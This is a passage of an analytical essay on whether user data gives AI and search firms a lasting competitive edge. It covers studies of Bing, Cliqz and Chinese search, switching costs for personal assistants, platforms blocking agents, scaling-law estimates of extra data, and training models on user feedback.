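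Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,354 people who search on desktop computers to measure the demand response. The participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for about ten weeks. At the start, 96 per cent of them used Google for most of their searches. The researchers left a control group alone and assigned the others at random to several treatments.

One group only had to choose a default search engine, and got help setting it. In this group, 1.2 per cent of the Google users chose Bing. The researchers offered another group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then asked them to choose freely. Fifty-eight per cent of the Google users who were offered $10 switched, and a third of those stayed with Bing when the payment ended. Two thirds of those who chose to stay said that Bing was better than they had expected.

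Another group was offered $10 to change their default search engine to Bing for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Among those who accepted, Bing still had 46 per cent of searches two months later. When asked why, 38 per cent of those who kept using Bing said they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort.

In the treatment most informative about the feedback loop, the extension made Bing worse for some of the people paid to use it by reversing the order of the ordinary search results. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, from about 24 per cent, and these users ended up with a lower opinion of Bing than the others did. Yet Bing's share of their later searches fell by only 3.4 points. In a sample of this size, a fall that small could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a fall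 of up to 9 points.

The damage to relevance was about twelve times as large as the improvement Bing would get from Google's data. If people respond to improvements as they do to damage, Bing would gain about 0.3 of a percentage point, and under 1 point even on the highest estimate. This calculation is rough and applies to people who have already tried Bing. Most Google users haven't, so they would not notice the improvement.

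Allcott and colleagues combined the logs with the experiment and found that the feedback loop added only about 1 per cent to the effect of any other change in the market ($g$ is about 0.01 in the notation above). Giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share at 88.9 per cent. By contrast, Bing's share rose from 11 to 24 per cent in a simulation where everyone paid attention, knew how good Bing was and could switch without effort.

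Google's users keep supplying it with data, as the second premise requires, but the data seems to have little to do with why they stay. Most prefer Google, many have never given Bing a fair trial, and about a third of people never reconsider their default. The experiment can't show how Google first got ahead, when both engines had less data and each extra search was more useful. It also covered only desktop searches by people who take online surveys, and they were better educated and richer than the average American.

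### A small engine with less data

Bing is a poor guide to what a newcomer faces, because it is already large. In April 2020, Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. They drew 5,000 queries, from very common to very rare, and Cliqz answered each one using twelve different amounts of its past click data, from all of it to a thousandth. The algorithm and the index of web pages stayed the same. Two research assistants and several hundred people hired online then rated results from Cliqz, Google and Bing for about 500 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them.

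For common queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about a fifth of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, the results were much worse and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Google's answers to rare queries were only slightly worse than its answers to common ones. Rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic in the sample, so a new engine that answers only common queries well will disappoint people most of the time.

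Because only the data varied, this is cleaner evidence than any comparison between companies. Klein and colleagues think it understates the effect of data, since an engine that really had less data would also have a worse-trained algorithm and noisier counts. But their method probably exaggerates the effect in one way. To simulate having less data, they multiplied each page's past clicks by a fraction and rounded down. At half the data, a page with ten past clicks kept five, but a page with a single click always lost it. If Cliqz had lost half its clicks at random, that page would have kept its click half the time. Single clicks matter most for rare queries, so the rounding may make those queries look more sensitive to data than they are.

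Klein and colleagues also leave open whether any amount of data would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level, since Google has a different algorithm and index. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

### Losing the leader's suggestions

Small firms sometimes borrow from the market leader instead of waiting to collect their own data. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) studied a Chinese technology company that did this when it entered the search market. Its app completed people's queries as they typed, using its own suggestions and some from the country's leading search engine. In a 108-day trial with 2.3 million users, the company stopped using the leader's suggestions for a random group of them.

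Clicks on suggestions in that group fell by 4.6 per cent in relative terms. The effect on the search itself was smaller. A 10 per cent drop in clicks on suggestions led to a 1.85 per cent drop in clicks on the top search result, so losing the leader's help reduced the company's clicks on the top result by less than 1 per cent.

The loss also shrank with time, from between 8.1 and 9 per cent in the first three weeks to between 3.6 and 4.5 per cent in the last three or four. Lei and colleagues found that the loss was smaller for queries on which the company had built up more searches of its own, which suggests that its own data was gradually replacing the leader's help. They tested and rejected several other explanations, including that users had simply adapted. A three-week trial would have made the leader's help look about twice as valuable as it turned out to be.

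The 4.6 per cent figure does not measure the value of data alone, because the company lost finished suggestions, which the leader had produced with its algorithms as well as its data. Lei and colleagues also cite an older study by Chiou and Tucker, who looked at what happened when companies such as Yahoo and Microsoft began keeping data on individuals for only 90 days. Clicks did not change, so the older personal records had added little, at least for those engines.

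### Why the results agree

Klein and colleagues conclude that small engines need more data to compete, while Allcott and colleagues conclude that giving Google's data to Bing would change very little. Both can be right, because the value of more data depends on how much an engine already has. Cliqz had hardly any data on most queries, where a few more clicks help a lot, whereas Bing already had most of the benefit that click data can provide. The Chinese company, whose suggestions had some 100 million monthly users, could make up about half of its initial loss in under four months.

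The two teams also mean different things by a "rare" query. The rare queries in the Cliqz study came up about once a week among users of Cliqz's software. An engine with a hundred times as many users would see the same query about a hundred times a week, so it would no longer be rare. On Bing, queries with fewer than 100 searches in a year accounted for about 39 per cent of searches. A study of two large engines by He and colleagues found that popular queries made up the majority of searches. Part of the 74 per cent therefore reflects Cliqz's small size.

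The Bing curve also applies to Harari's comparison between a billion people and a million, and to the more realistic rival that has a hundred million. Going from a hundred million users to a billion is 3.3 doublings, which adds about 2 percentage points to the click-through rate. The extra nine hundred million users improve a search engine only about as much as the first few dozen searches improve its answer to a new query.

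A newcomer therefore faces a real barrier, which supports the claim that concentrated data harms competition. The evidence gives much less support to the claim that the leader's advantage keeps growing, because the leader gains so little from each further user. However, none of the three studies measured whether data makes innovation cheaper or how much rivals cut their investment as a result, which is the mechanism Prüfer and Schottmüller proposed. A small but permanent disadvantage might still put investors off.

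### From search to general-purpose AI

The evidence from search shows that a firm can have a real data feedback loop and nine tenths of the market, yet gain almost no further advantage from the loop. The numbers may not apply to AI models, which differ from search in ways that could make more data either more or less of an advantage.

A click mostly improves a search engine's results for that query and similar ones. A language model uses the same parameters for every subject, so training it on one person's correction to a tax answer may also change its answers to other questions. That could make a piece of usage data more useful than a click. But a model can also answer new questions from what it learned in public text, which could make usage data less useful. Allcott and colleagues considered a mild version of this problem when they allowed Bing to learn from related queries. Their results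 hardly changed, but learning from related queries is much narrower than the general learning of a language model.

Demand for AI models may also differ from demand for search. Search is free, and most people barely react when the results get worse. A company that pays for an AI model may test several and switch when one does better. Demand would then respond much more to quality than it did in the experiment with Bing, and a small lead in quality could bring in many customers and their data.

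Language models may also have changed search since these studies. The Bing logs end in January 2023, a month before Microsoft built a version of ChatGPT into Bing. A language model might be able to judge whether a page answers a rare query without data on past clicks. If so, Google's advantage on rare queries would be smaller now than when Cliqz closed, but these studies cannot show whether that has happened.

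Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a preprint, try to derive the tipping point for AI from theory. In their model, firms compete to sell access to AI models, and each firm's customers drive a data feedback loop. A firm's stock of data $D$ grows with its usage $Q$ and shrinks as old data goes stale:

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\eta\,Q-\mu\,D$$

Zhang and Zhang call the ratio $\eta/\mu$ the "flywheel intensity", where $\eta$ is the rate at which usage turns into good training data and $\mu$ is the rate at which data loses its value. They simulated four firms, one of which started with 10 per cent more data than the rest. That firm's lead faded when the intensity was below about 1.5, but grew into a monopoly when it was higher. They argue that AI companies' growing reliance on user feedback pushes the industry over this threshold.

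No measurement of the intensity supports this. Zhang and Zhang set it at 1.2 in their main simulation, and the only reason they give is that 1.2 lies below the threshold. They take customers' sensitivity to quality from unspecified estimates of how easily one model replaces another. They also assume that doubling both data and computing power more than doubles capability, on the grounds that models acquire new abilities suddenly as they grow. Two other inputs are loosely based on evidence. They draw the relative weight of computing power from AI companies' cost disclosures, and the penalty for falling behind from how quickly old models such as GPT-3 lost customers.

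The formula for the threshold has problems of its own. In simplified notation, the market tips if

$$\frac{\eta\,Q}{\mu\,D}\times a\times b>c$$

where $a$ is the response of market share to a better model, $b$ is the response of the model to more data, and $c$ is a force that pulls the firms back together. Zhang and Zhang evaluate this at a steady state, where new data exactly replaces stale data. But then $\eta Q$ equals $\mu D$, the first factor is 1, and the flywheel intensity drops out of the condition. With their own values, $a$ is 1.875, $b$ is 0.845 and $c$ is 0.6. The left side comes to about 1.58, so the market should tip at any intensity, including the 1.2 at which their simulation finds stable competition. Using $\eta/\mu$ itself as the first factor, as they do in part of the proof, doesn't rescue the result, because the threshold would then be about 0.38 instead of 1.5.

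The force $c$, the faster loss of value that firms suffer when they fall behind, is also doubtful. It closes the gap between firms in the formula but widens it elsewhere in the same paper, where Zhang and Zhang describe a "Death Spiral".

The general idea behind the model is sound. A market could tip towards one firm if returns to data are large enough and demand responds strongly enough, and Allcott and colleagues accept this for search. They estimated both effects from logs and an experiment and found them small. Zhang and Zhang had to assume the size of both effects for AI models.

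## Assistants that know their user

An assistant that has handled someone's mail, travel and shopping for two years is harder to replace than a search engine, because much of the assistant's usefulness comes from that person's history. Someone who switches from Google to Bing can type the same searches and loses very little.

In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, a talk that draws on his research with the economist Julian Wright, Hagiu (2024) explains why across-user and within-user learning protect a firm in different ways. Across-user learning produces "data network effects", which make the product more attractive even to people who have never used it. Within-user learning produces "compounding switching costs", which grow as a person uses the product more.

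Suppose an assistant's value to one user is

$$V = q + a(N) + w(n)$$

Here $q$ is the assistant's quality at launch, $a(N)$ is the improvement from the data of all $N$ users, and $w(n)$ is the improvement from the $n$ tasks this user has given it. For someone choosing a first assistant, $w$ is zero for every assistant, so only $q$ and $a$ matter. For someone who has given assistant A a thousand tasks, a rival with the same $q$ and $a$ is worse by $w(1000)$, and the gap grows with every further task they give A.

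Within-user learning therefore helps a firm keep existing customers but does little to attract new ones. Google is a partial exception because it can let Gemini consult years of a new user's email on the first day if that person already uses Gmail.

Hagiu contrasts this with Craigslist, an American classified advertising site that doesn't require an account. A seller who leaves loses no personal history, but will find few buyers elsewhere until the buyers move too. Assistants are nearly the reverse, because a user can leave without waiting for anyone else but has to give up their history with the assistant.

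This gap lets a firm raise its price or offer worse service until the user would rather start again elsewhere. While rivals still hope to win, they may subsidise new users, which benefits those users. According to Hagiu, users lose that benefit once the leader is so far ahead that the challenger gives up. He adds that a data-sharing policy can also hurt users, because it gives firms less reason to compete for them.

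### Leaving after two years

Suppose a woman has used assistant A for two years and is offered assistant B, which has a better model. She keeps her mail and photographs because they are in accounts outside the assistant. If A allows it, she can download her old conversations. She can also ask A to write out what it has stored about her and paste the text into B. But what A has inferred from her habits and corrections may exist only in a form that B cannot use. Hagiu points out that a log of someone's activity contains the provider's data as well as the user's, so it is less obvious that a competitor should get it.

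She also has to connect B to her accounts and set its permissions again. A shared technical standard makes connecting easier. Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* describes the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now support. It lets a shop build one connection that works with several assistants. But she still has to grant B access, and any discounts or partnerships A has negotiated stay with A.

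How much better must B be? Say A saves her two hours a week, 90 minutes because its model is good and 30 because it knows her. B starts with no knowledge of her and takes six months, at a steady pace, to catch up. Over those 26 weeks she loses an average of 15 minutes a week, or 390 minutes in all. Reconnecting her accounts takes another 120. If she looks a year ahead, B's model must make up

$$\frac{390+120}{52}\approx 9.8\ \text{minutes a week}$$

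That is 11 per cent more than the 90 minutes A's model saves her. If B's model is only 5 per cent better, she should stay with A. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Extra minutes B's model must save per week | Lead B's model needs |
|---|---|---|
| The case above | 9.8 | 11% |
| B can import four fifths of what A knows about her | 3.8 | 4% |
| B comes preinstalled and already connected to her accounts | 7.5 | 8% |
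| She runs both, and gives B only tasks that need no history | Anything above zero | Almost none |
| B takes two years to catch up | 24.8 | 28% |
| She decides on the basis of the first four weeks | 57.7 | 64% |

These numbers are illustrations. The 30-minute figure is the most important, and measuring its real value would take an experiment like the one in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to try Bing.

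The last row shows how a sensible person might choose wrongly. In the first month she has just spent two hours on settings and B still knows little about her, so B looks worse than A even if switching would leave her clearly better off within a year. Preinstallation probably matters more than the table suggests, because many people in the Bing experiment had never considered an alternative to their default. It can also discourage switching, since people often already use the assistant that came with their phone.

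Running both assistants removes most of the barrier, but she may have to pay for a second subscription, and whatever she gives to B adds nothing to A's record of her. B might also help her move. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) predicts that AI will lower search and switching costs in other markets, and an agent that can fill in forms could presumably help a new user set it up.

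### Why an agent might be harder to leave

Von Thun observes that AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so their developers are looking for another way to keep customers. He thinks agents could be that way. A person can put the same question to any chatbot, but an agent may have detailed information about what its user likes, partnerships with the user's favourite brands, and access to the user's calendar, email account and banking app.

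He also accuses the large platforms of giving their own agents an unfair advantage. He says they build these agents into products people already use, with Gemini in Android and Google's search engine, Muse in Instagram and WhatsApp, and Copilot in Office. He says they also limit rivals' access to those products and buy up possible challengers. He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive but doubts it will stay that way for long.

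The Open Markets Institute, where von Thun works, says its latest report on agents shows how they could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. In the institute's earlier report, *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation. This matters for lock-in because users who can't tell that their agent has begun to favour its owner's partners have no reason to leave.

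France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has similar worries. Its *AI agents*, published with its opinion of July 2026, said that storing users' histories allows more personal service but makes moving to another agent "costly and difficult". The authority found that newcomers can enter the market fairly easily by using someone else's model, but that growing is harder because the large firms already reach people through their phones, browsers and office software. It based this on an inquiry that drew about 40 contributions, which are good evidence of what the industry thinks but don't measure how many users are stuck with their current agent.

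The technology doesn't require this tie. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes an open-source agent by the developer Peter Steinberger. Its Gateway program runs on the user's own device, where it stores memory and preferences and manages the connections to email and calendar. For each task, the Gateway sends the relevant details to the model the user has chosen, and the user can switch models with a one-line command. With this agent, the woman in the example could replace A's model with B's and keep her stored memory, preferences and connections.

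Several companies have imitated OpenClaw, including Xiaomi and the chip maker Nvidia. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) urges researchers to develop agents that serve the user instead of a platform, and OpenClaw shows that at least part of this is practical. But most people use the assistant that comes with their phone, and an agent that runs at home still needs permission from shops and banks to use their services.

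### Shops, banks and messaging services that say no

Many companies refuse to let AI agents use their services. Steve Dempsey, a technology commentator writing in the Irish news site The Journal, lists examples from several industries. Delta Air Lines has stopped agents from booking flights. JPMorgan Chase has said it will block outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts, and Citi and Bank of America have followed. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, gives access only to agents in its paid licensing programme. Amazon has blocked Muse and is fighting the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

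Some of these refusals protect customers. Dempsey accepts that a bank may be right to keep out software that could empty a savings account. But he also asks why a person who can hire a broker to find a cheaper mortgage shouldn't be able to use a software agent for the same task.

The refusals make it harder to say who gains from agents. By blocking Muse, Amazon limits Meta, one of the giants von Thun is worried about. But Meta has made deals with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy that let its assistant shop with them. A start-up with a better model and no such deals may be less useful to a shopper than Muse. Each private agreement gives customers another reason to choose an agent for its contracts. A common standard for connections can't help if the shop refuses to connect. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) discusses a draft American bill that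 would require large platforms to admit agents that their customers choose.

WhatsApp is the clearest case of a platform owner keeping rivals out. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude companies whose main service there is an AI assistant. Meta argued that the service was for businesses to communicate with their customers, and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms, and the European Commission later imposed interim measures to restore free access. Meanwhile, Meta's own assistant was built into WhatsApp's search bar, and users could not remove it.

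### What users have done so far

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) thinks critics are too quick to assume that assistants will repeat the history of search and social networks. ICLE describes itself as a non-profit research centre, which does not identify its funders, and its conclusions suit the large platforms.

ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from early 2026, argues that a person gains little from others using the same assistant, that new companies keep entering and raising money, and that leaders change quickly. ChatGPT's share of the world's chatbot traffic fell from about 86 per cent in the year to March 2025 to roughly 65 per cent in January 2026. Meta AI had less than 1 per cent that month, even though it is built into WhatsApp. ICLE also cites the American judge Amit Mehta, who refused to ban Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome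 browser because rivals promote their own AI in the same way.

ICLE's figure for Meta AI may be misleading. Its ChatGPT figure comes from web traffic, and if the Meta AI figure does too, it leaves out people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp, where Meta bundles it.

More recent estimates also show ChatGPT losing market share. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* cites data from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, which put ChatGPT's share at 46.4 per cent in May 2026, Gemini's at 27.7 and Claude's at 10.3. ChatGPT's share had been falling since September 2025. The French authority's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* puts the three firms' combined share at more than 84 per cent. BTW Media reports that the authority also used Sensor Tower's data, so its figure does not independently confirm EMARKETER's.

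ICLE can cite these figures to show that a market leader lost a large part of its share within a year. Von Thun can reply that much of that share went to Google, which could promote Gemini through Android and Search, and that three companies still have most of the market.

An assistant's share can also fall without any of its users leaving. Suppose an assistant has 60 of a market's 100 users. If 50 more people start using assistants and ten of them choose this one, its share falls from 60 to 47 per cent although nobody has switched. Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT, whose app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), while its share was falling. Measuring the switching rate would require following the same people over time and counting how many stop using one assistant after taking up another.

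Apptopia, another firm that tracks apps, looked at people who downloaded a second assistant and compared their use of the first in the 30 days before and after. For every combination of apps except one, people kept using the new app and also spent more time in the old one than before. The exception was ChatGPT users who added Claude, who then spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT.

That may not show loyalty to the first assistant, because Apptopia measured the average time per daily active user. This average leaves out anyone who doesn't open ChatGPT on a given day, so it could miss people who switched assistants and now open ChatGPT half as often or have deleted it. People who download a second assistant may also be finding more uses for AI in general, which would raise their time in both.

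Evidence conflicts on how many people use several assistants. *State of Consumer AI 2025*, by the venture capital firm a16z, reports that for most of 2025 fewer than 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider, and that only 9 per cent of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. EMARKETER, writing in 2026, compares consumers' movement between assistants to switching between video streaming services. Habits may have changed between the two reports, but EMARKETER gives no rate to compare with a16z's.

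Some users do leave when they have a reason. After OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense in early 2026, ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate tripled in a month, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Without the starting rate, that could still be a small number of people. Grok's daily users in the United States fell by 28.2 per cent from April 2026, by Apptopia's count, even though its owner has a social network to promote it.

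Nearly all of these figures concern chatbots. They show that chatbots have a fairly weak hold on their users, as von Thun himself says, but it is too early to tell whether agents will have a stronger one. Most of the personal agents that worry him are only months old, and nobody has two years of history with Muse.

### Keeping customers without the best model

Lock-in is probably strongest among businesses, where it is also easiest to see that it has little to do with a model's capability. Hagiu gives the example of a company with its own customised version of ChatGPT. The system works better for employees the more they use it, but none of what it learns passes into the general model. OpenAI gains a customer who would find it hard to leave, without improving its next model.

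The consultancy Fideres makes the same contrast in *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*. It calls capability "a fragile moat" because the leading models overtake one another every few months, while the workflows, connections and staff training that a business builds around a model are much harder to replace. etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports similar findings from the economist Mert Demirer and his co-authors: the number of commercial models is growing, prices are falling steeply, and no model is best at everything. A firm in such a market can fall behind and still keep many of its customers for years.

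Apple has the devices, the customers and their personal records, but it is basing its next models on Gemini under an agreement with Google. Its customers' attachment to their iPhones put Apple in a position to get a leading model from another company, but did not give it one of its own.

Having more customers can still help a firm build more capable models than its rivals. Customers who stay bring in revenue that pays for chips and researchers, though the firm could get that money from any other profitable business. Consumers who stay also keep producing prompts and corrections, and if the firm's terms let it train on them, one person's history can improve the model for everyone. How much this helps the firm build the best model depends on how much a model can learn from such records.

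## Whether user data makes AI more capable

The third premise is that user data lets firms that hold it build better models than rivals can build without it. This depends partly on what a model learns from such data and whether a rival could teach its own model the same things another way.

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published an essay in 2026 on whether a shortage of training data would hold up AI progress. It distinguishes three things that additional data can bring:

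- **Quantity** is more of what a developer already has, such as more encyclopedia articles.
- **Quality** is data that teaches the same skills to a higher standard, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematical problem.
- **Coverage** is data about skills or knowledge missing from the existing dataset, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

### Doubling the text

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built with it. It predicts a model's *loss*, the average error in predicting the next token (a fragment of text, about 0.8 of an English word).

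$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third, the data term, shrinks as the model trains on more text.

Suppose a developer has trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3 in 2024, and can add another 15 trillion from its users' private messages and files. With the constants published in 2022, the data term falls from

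$$\frac{410.7}{(15\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx 0.084 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{410.7}{(30\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx 0.069$$

Since $E$ alone is 1.69, doubling the data reduces the total loss by less than 1 per cent.

The true gain is probably smaller. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the 2022 constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants, and later confirmed that its program for finding the best values had stopped too early. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 experiments. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the results and got a steeper curve again. The table shows the data term under each set of constants.

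| Constants | Exponent $\beta$ | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 30 trillion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
| 2022, before rounding | 0.285 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
| 2024 correction | 0.366 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| 2026 refit | 0.459 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

A rival without the private text could also get the same improvement by building a larger model. With the 2024 constants, a model of 400 billion parameters would need to be about 1.65 times as large. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the larger model would take less computation than training the original on twice the text, though the larger model would cost more to run. With the 2022 constants, the model would need to be about three times as large.

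This example gives only a rough estimate. It applies the Chinchilla formula to 15 trillion tokens, but the experiments behind the formula used at most about 500 billion. It also assumes that people's messages are as varied and useful as the text the developer already had, and it ignores post-training. Because loss is an average over all text, a very small improvement in it could hide a large one on the few passages that require, say, knowledge of chemistry. A firm whose private data contained knowledge available nowhere else might therefore gain more than the formula predicts, but that gain would come from what the data covered rather than from its quantity.

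### How much private text there is

Private text may total roughly four times the text on the part of the web that search engines index. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research institute Epoch AI that was later updated, estimated that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with an uncertainty range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It put the text on closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram at about one quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, and the text in messaging apps at about another quadrillion.

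Training datasets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the public text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Adding all the private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. A firm with the indexed web and exclusive access to one of the two private stocks would have about three times as much text as a rival with only the indexed web. At the same growth rate, that is a head start of roughly fifteen months.

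Villalobos and colleagues think private text would be less useful than its volume suggests, because social media posts are probably of much lower quality than web pages and the text is split among several companies. Using it would also seriously violate people's privacy and would probably lead to lawsuits. Much of the message text is on WhatsApp, where Meta cannot read it.

### What money can buy instead

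A model can learn little from a family's messages about school pickup that it couldn't learn from public text. Private files such as contracts, financial records and engineering plans can be more useful, but many of the best ones belong to businesses whose service agreements bar training on them.

Developers can pay experts for higher-quality data. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples for its AI. At that rate, a hundred bankers cost $600,000 for a 40-hour week, which any well-funded laboratory can afford. Mercor, a marketplace for such expert work, reportedly had gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Forethought warns that revenue figures like this overstate how much expert work goes into the best models, because they also include the companies' margins,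 ordinary crowd work and sales to other customers.

Paying people to write can improve the quality of training data, but it is too expensive a way to increase the quantity. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, contains a comparable number of words.

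Developers can also train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each task many times, and training reinforces whatever it did in the attempts that passed. Because checking a hard answer is often easier than finding it, this method can produce better solutions than the people who set the tasks could have written. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, with the rules determining which side had won. A laboratory needs computing power and good tasks for this kind of training, but it doesn't need users.

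The evidence on synthetic data is more mixed. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which over a year would come close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. But models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to produce increasingly uniform text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem, and synthetic data works best in mathematics, programming and games, where software can filter out mistakes.

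Given these alternatives, the first two parts of Forethought's division offer little reason for the fear. A greater quantity of data adds little, and a rival can buy or produce a good deal of high-quality data. But no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful or a report is what the boss wanted, so the user's reaction is hard to replace in those cases.

### Finished work and work in progress

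Microsoft's GitHub, where millions of programmers store their code, has described lacking the data to train a model that would predict a programmer's next change, because nobody had a dataset of people editing code in real time. Its staff first trained the model on pull requests, which are finished sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to review. The model was too cautious. It avoided unfinished code, often suggested nothing, and did worse in practice than an ordinary language model.

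GitHub had a huge store of finished code, but an AI agent needs to learn the steps involved in writing it. Many other large collections of user data probably have the same limitation. Gmail contains the email that someone finally sent, and Drive contains the finished spreadsheet, rather than the steps that led to them.

Usage data can fill this gap because it records people at work. A *task trace* shows which files an agent opened, which commands it ran and where the user stepped in. Screen recordings show the same for work a person does by hand. Google already uses screenshots from some of its agent's sessions to improve its services, and these cover activity that an email archive does not.

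A firm can get recordings of people at work without having billions of users. In Forethought's example, a thousand people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. In four months, they would produce some 300 years of experience per job. This would be expensive, and employers might object, but a laboratory with no consumer products could organise it as well as Google could.

### Learning from the user's next message

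Usage data also has the advantage of showing how people react to a particular answer. Developers have long used it to decide what to show. According to Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, GitHub's coding assistant was already using a small model in 2022 to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. One of the model's eleven inputs was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion.

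Training on such reactions goes further by changing the model that writes the suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple version. If the programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion, the software records a success. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the programmer types something else, it records a failure. Training then makes suggestions like the accepted ones more likely.

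Conversations are harder to use because people rarely say clearly whether a response was good. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25 per cent of the users' messages expressed praise or satisfaction, but in 26.5 per cent the user tried again with some feedback, for instance by asking for more detail.

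The team, from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used this feedback to train a small version of Llama with eight billion parameters. The model rewrote its unsatisfactory answers to address the user's complaint. A filter removed poor rewrites, and the model was then trained to favour the remaining ones over the originals. The team had another AI model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original answers in conversations kept out of training. The small model's answers won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52 per cent afterwards.

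However, most of this gain did not depend on the feedback. When the model rewrote its answers without seeing what the user had said about them, it still reached 46.3 per cent. The feedback accounts for 5.7 of the 19.5 points. It made even less difference on AlpacaEval, a standard test of how well a model follows instructions, where the scores were 35.2 with feedback and 34.7 without. The comparison still relied on questions from real users, but anyone can download the collection they came from.

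Without the filter, training on users' feedback improved the results by only about 3 points. Jin and colleagues also report that scores on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8, but the "users" in that experiment were simulated, and the mistakes they pointed out came from an existing dataset in which people had marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. One result does favour firms with many customers. Conversations from 1,268 people were more useful than the same amount of data from ten people, though a small company can also reach 1,268 users.

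Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on conversations without a filter or any ratings. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers that yes, water is wet, and the user complains. The software then shows the model the complaint together with the original question, and calculates how likely each token of the old answer would have been if the model had known about the complaint from the start. For token $y_i$, the training signal is

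$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the token, $x$ is the conversation up to the answer, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the token. If the complaint makes a token less likely, the signal is negative and training discourages the token. Here it would discourage the unwanted words after "yes".

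The team trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildChat. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a test of general knowledge. A smaller Qwen model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematical and coding prompts. The other two models mostly gained about a point or stayed the same.

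Both studies show that models can learn something from ordinary users at very low cost. But the models were far less capable than the leading ones, and what helps a weak model follow instructions may not help a strong one solve harder problems. The training sets were also tiny compared with a large firm's logs. The results therefore cannot show whether returns to usage data diminish as quickly as returns to clicks did in Bing's logs.

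### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor has come closest to publishing an account of such training on a commercial scale. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, to train its coding model, Composer, on live use. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

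Companies do this because they can build a copy of a programmer's computer for the model to practise on, but they can't easily simulate the programmer who gives the instructions.

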